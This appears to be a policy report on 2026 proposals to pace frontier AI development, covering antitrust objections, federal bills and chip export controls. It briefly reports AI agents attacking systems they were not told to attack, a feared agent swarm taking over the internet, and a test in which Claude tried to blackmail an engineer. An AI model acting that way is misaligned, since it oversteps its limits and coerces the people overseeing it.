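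The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories feared that AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. Society might then need to buy time. But each company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", since one that slowed alone would fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from this problem. The signatories therefore wanted any mechanism for slowing down to be international and to cover the whole frontier, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

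IFP, a Washington think tank, found the case partly convincing. It concluded that there was evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that much less was known about how far such automation would accelerate the field or how dangerous it would be. It called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, but still thought some preparation worthwhile.

By September the demands were more direct. On the 4th, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to immediately agree on a pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On the 12th, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how quickly they improve their models.

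Amodei gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, because current models had become powerful enough to reveal what goes wrong in them. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree.

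Anthropic itself committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders from an organisation such as METR who would have ongoing access much like an employee's. They could then check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, although compliance would be hard to verify.

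Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly supported the proposals the same day. This fell well short of a pact, since none of them is reported to have accepted a particular limit. Anthropic's promise was firmer, but evaluators would only make it possible to check whether a company was keeping to a limit it had accepted, without slowing anything down themselves.

Some critics agreed with Amodei about the danger but disagreed about who should deal with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race was likely to lead to bad outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Toda Peace Institute considered a coalition of democracies too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei described. It wanted the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verification,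 with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks.

### The antitrust objection

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, which could include a promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly. Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption.

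Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the defendants' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply. The statements are easy to prove, but it will be harder to show that three executives made an agreement by publicly approving of a fourth one's essay.

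Nicholas Felstead had already replied to the broader objection in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He argued that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating even when the public would clearly benefit. He thought the law could make room for such work without abandoning its core principles. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he added that policymakers already have the tools to do this. For instance, the Justice Department can send companies a letter saying in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop customers from suing, however, so it would have given the four companies only partial protection.

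The reply is also stronger for sharing information than for a joint pause. Companies that exchange information about flaws, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do, can still compete on their products. Clearer rules for these exchanges would directly affect Sellitto's work on the Forum's board. A joint pause would suspend part of the competition, and a later article in Lawfare treats it as the most acute form of the antitrust problem.

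Washington has shown little interest in granting an exemption. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate outside antitrust law. Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had nonetheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go far beyond the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had described in September, which made it easier for the administration to portray the request as an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position.

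## Anthropic's case in Washington: AI legislation, chip controls and China

Sellitto has made no known public statements about US AI legislation, chip controls or China, although his job in 2023 covered competition between nations. His colleagues have made Anthropic's case to Congress.

Dario Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips, require testing and auditing of powerful new models, and fund NIST to improve the tests (U.S. Senate, 2023). Jack Clark testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. He said in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. The members were interested in both the race and safety.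 thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts that one of them asked about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer.

On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. Chhabra had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, so he was partly criticising his own work. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Amodei to testify on 17 December, after state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to run a spying campaign. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's frontier red team, appeared instead.

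### From publishing results to blocking models

Anthropic's mildest proposal is a law requiring AI companies to publish their evaluations of catastrophic risks and summaries of their safety tests. It has supported state laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois. Under such a law, a company could still release a dangerous model, but regulators, customers and journalists could check what it did against what it had promised.

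Anthropic also wants the federal government to develop common tests, because published results are hard to compare if every developer chooses its own. In March 2025 it asked the White House to build up the government's ability to test models for national security risks (Anthropic, 2025). It has since argued for well-funded testing teams inside NIST. CAISI's testing of Anthropic's models is still voluntary.

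By June 2026 Anthropic thought that publication was no longer enough. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow and called for governments to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this as far beyond anything under serious discussion in Washington. Under the framework that Anthropic published with the essay, developers of the most capable models would have to test for catastrophic risks, bring in independent evaluators, and keep disclosing their risk assessments and any safety incidents.

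Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework. Preemption by a weaker law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Even if the federal law were strong enough, the paper would still let states regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

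In October Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which cast doubt on how firmly the company would hold to these positions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law, and feared that if Congress passed a weak bill it would not later pass a stronger one. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive. Within days the company said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

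The discussion draft is better evidence than Amodei's essays of what Anthropic would have accepted that autumn, because lawmakers can copy draft text straight into law. But a discussion draft is an opening offer, and a company may ask for less in a bill than in an essay because it wants the bill to pass.

### The speed limit

Amodei asked for much more on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which names five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

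Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the details. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer uses it. Government testers or licensed private ones could block releases and internal training. If a model crossed a set capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security, its developer would have to stop training and deploying it.

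The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Amodei would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successor. During that wait, evaluators could look for faults that the new model might otherwise pass on.

Anthropic has adopted its own experimental 14-day wait, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work. The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.

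Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the critical point. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. With the wait that Amodei proposes for the law, the total would be 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two for safety research that he hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits because the developer's staff and older models could continue the same research during each wait.

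Häggström wants development to stop. Amodei considers that infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The law's prospects are uncertain. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January and that their leaders have joined the calls for a bill. But Trump could veto it, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

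### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, has long opposed this programme. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it spread fear to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), referring to the state departments of motor vehicles, which Americans associate with queues and paperwork. The objection is that developers who need an official's permission would have to wait for it while competitors abroad keep going.

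Amodei answered the first charge in a statement that October, saying that Anthropic shared the administration's goal of keeping America's lead. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Fortune responded to the second charge by arguing that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The exemption is a good reply to the concern about start-ups, but it does not show that Anthropic gains nothing from the rules. The reply about other industries is weaker, because drug makers do well under a strict regulator but new drugs still take years to reach patients. Since November, Anthropic has also been openly asking for a law that slows the industry down. Sacks is right about that effect, so the disagreement is over whether the extra safety is worth the delay.

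### Why Anthropic wants chip controls

Anthropic is much more willing to slow down Chinese developers. *2028*, a paper Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, makes the case at length. Clark had talked about winning a race, but the paper warns that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest and argues that democracies should stay ahead, because whoever leads will shape the rules for AI and could use AI for repression or war.

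The argument begins with computing power, or compute, because most of the improvement in AI models has come from training them with more of it. Better algorithms also help, but researchers find them by running experiments, which need compute too. As AI takes over more of that research, the developer with the most chips should pull further ahead.

The most capable chips come from American companies, and the machines and factories that make them are mostly in allied countries, so Washington and its allies can limit China's supply. Chinese manufacturers cannot replace that supply soon because they lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips require.

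Yet the best Chinese models were probably only several months behind when the paper came out. Anthropic's explanation is that the controls leak:

- Smugglers bring banned chips into China. In an earlier submission to the government, Anthropic mentioned processors hidden in false baby bumps and packed with live lobsters.
- Chinese companies use banned chips in foreign data centres. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. US export law at the time covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.
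- Chinese developers distil American models. They open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect a stronger model's answers and train their own models on them, which costs far less than doing the original research.

Anthropic accordingly wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more money for enforcement, and a law stating plainly that such distillation is illegal. Its main figures come from several places:

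| Figure in the paper | Origin |
|---|---|
| Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027 | An analysis of the two companies' product plans |
| With tighter controls, the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector | One study's estimate |
| Smugglers diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China | Charges by US prosecutors against three people |
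| A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models | CAISI |
| The US could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Anthropic's own projection |

The Huawei percentages match those of Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who argues for keeping the controls. The projected lead deserves the most caution because it depends on Congress and the administration acting to close the leaks, and on those efforts working.

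People outside the company share the concern about leaks. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent reports suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

Anthropic has opposed sales of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China, even though Nvidia was a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor noted. In January 2026, as Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The next month he met Senator Elizabeth Warren, who then announced a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

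In September Anthropic left ITI, a large technology trade group. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that ITI had urged Congress to strip three export-control bills from the annual defence bill, and that Anthropic supported all three. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip exports to adversaries, the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking tools.

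### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia argues that the controls shut American companies out of a huge market and leave it to Huawei, which gains the revenue and customers it needs to catch up. In Nvidia's view, the United States would be better off if Chinese developers depended on American chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. Nvidia also dismissed the smuggling stories about baby bumps and lobsters as "tall tales", though later prosecutions make large-scale smuggling harder to deny.

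Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls, and that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia despite that spending. It also quotes Chinese executives, including one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and rejected the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

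These replies are fairly convincing for the next two or three years, the period Anthropic considers decisive. They are less convincing for the long run, since the controls may have made an existing Chinese programme more urgent. The narrow gap between Chinese and American models is also a problem for Anthropic's argument, because developers with so little compute should be much further behind if compute matters as much as the company says. Leaks in the controls may explain this, or Chinese researchers may be better at working with few chips than Anthropic acknowledges. Stricter enforcement would help settle the question, because the gap should widen if Anthropic is right. Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

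### Asking a rival to slow down

Amodei wants Washington to seek China's cooperation on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". But Chinese leaders have little reason to accept limits from a country that openly aims to keep them one or two years behind. They could easily see a proposal for pacing as another way to protect the American lead.

Anthropic argues that talks are most likely to succeed when one country has a large lead. In a close race, companies feel pressure to skip safety work and governments hesitate to regulate, whereas a country well ahead can be more cautious and has more influence over the other. The history of arms control gives some reason to doubt this. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. That is only one case, but it suggests that the weaker side may prefer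 to catch up before it negotiates.

Chip controls and pacing are more compatible if China never agrees to anything. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they had to hold back each new generation of models for 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not, that lead could disappear within a few generations. Controls that stretched it to 12 to 24 months would give American companies more room to slow down on their own. But the more Washington relies on such controls, the more reason Beijing has to distrust an offer of joint limits.

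Some cooperation has begun anyway. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move. The hotline resembles the confidence-building measures the United States promoted for cyberspace when Sellitto worked at the White House, and it does not require either side to slow its AI development or give up chips.
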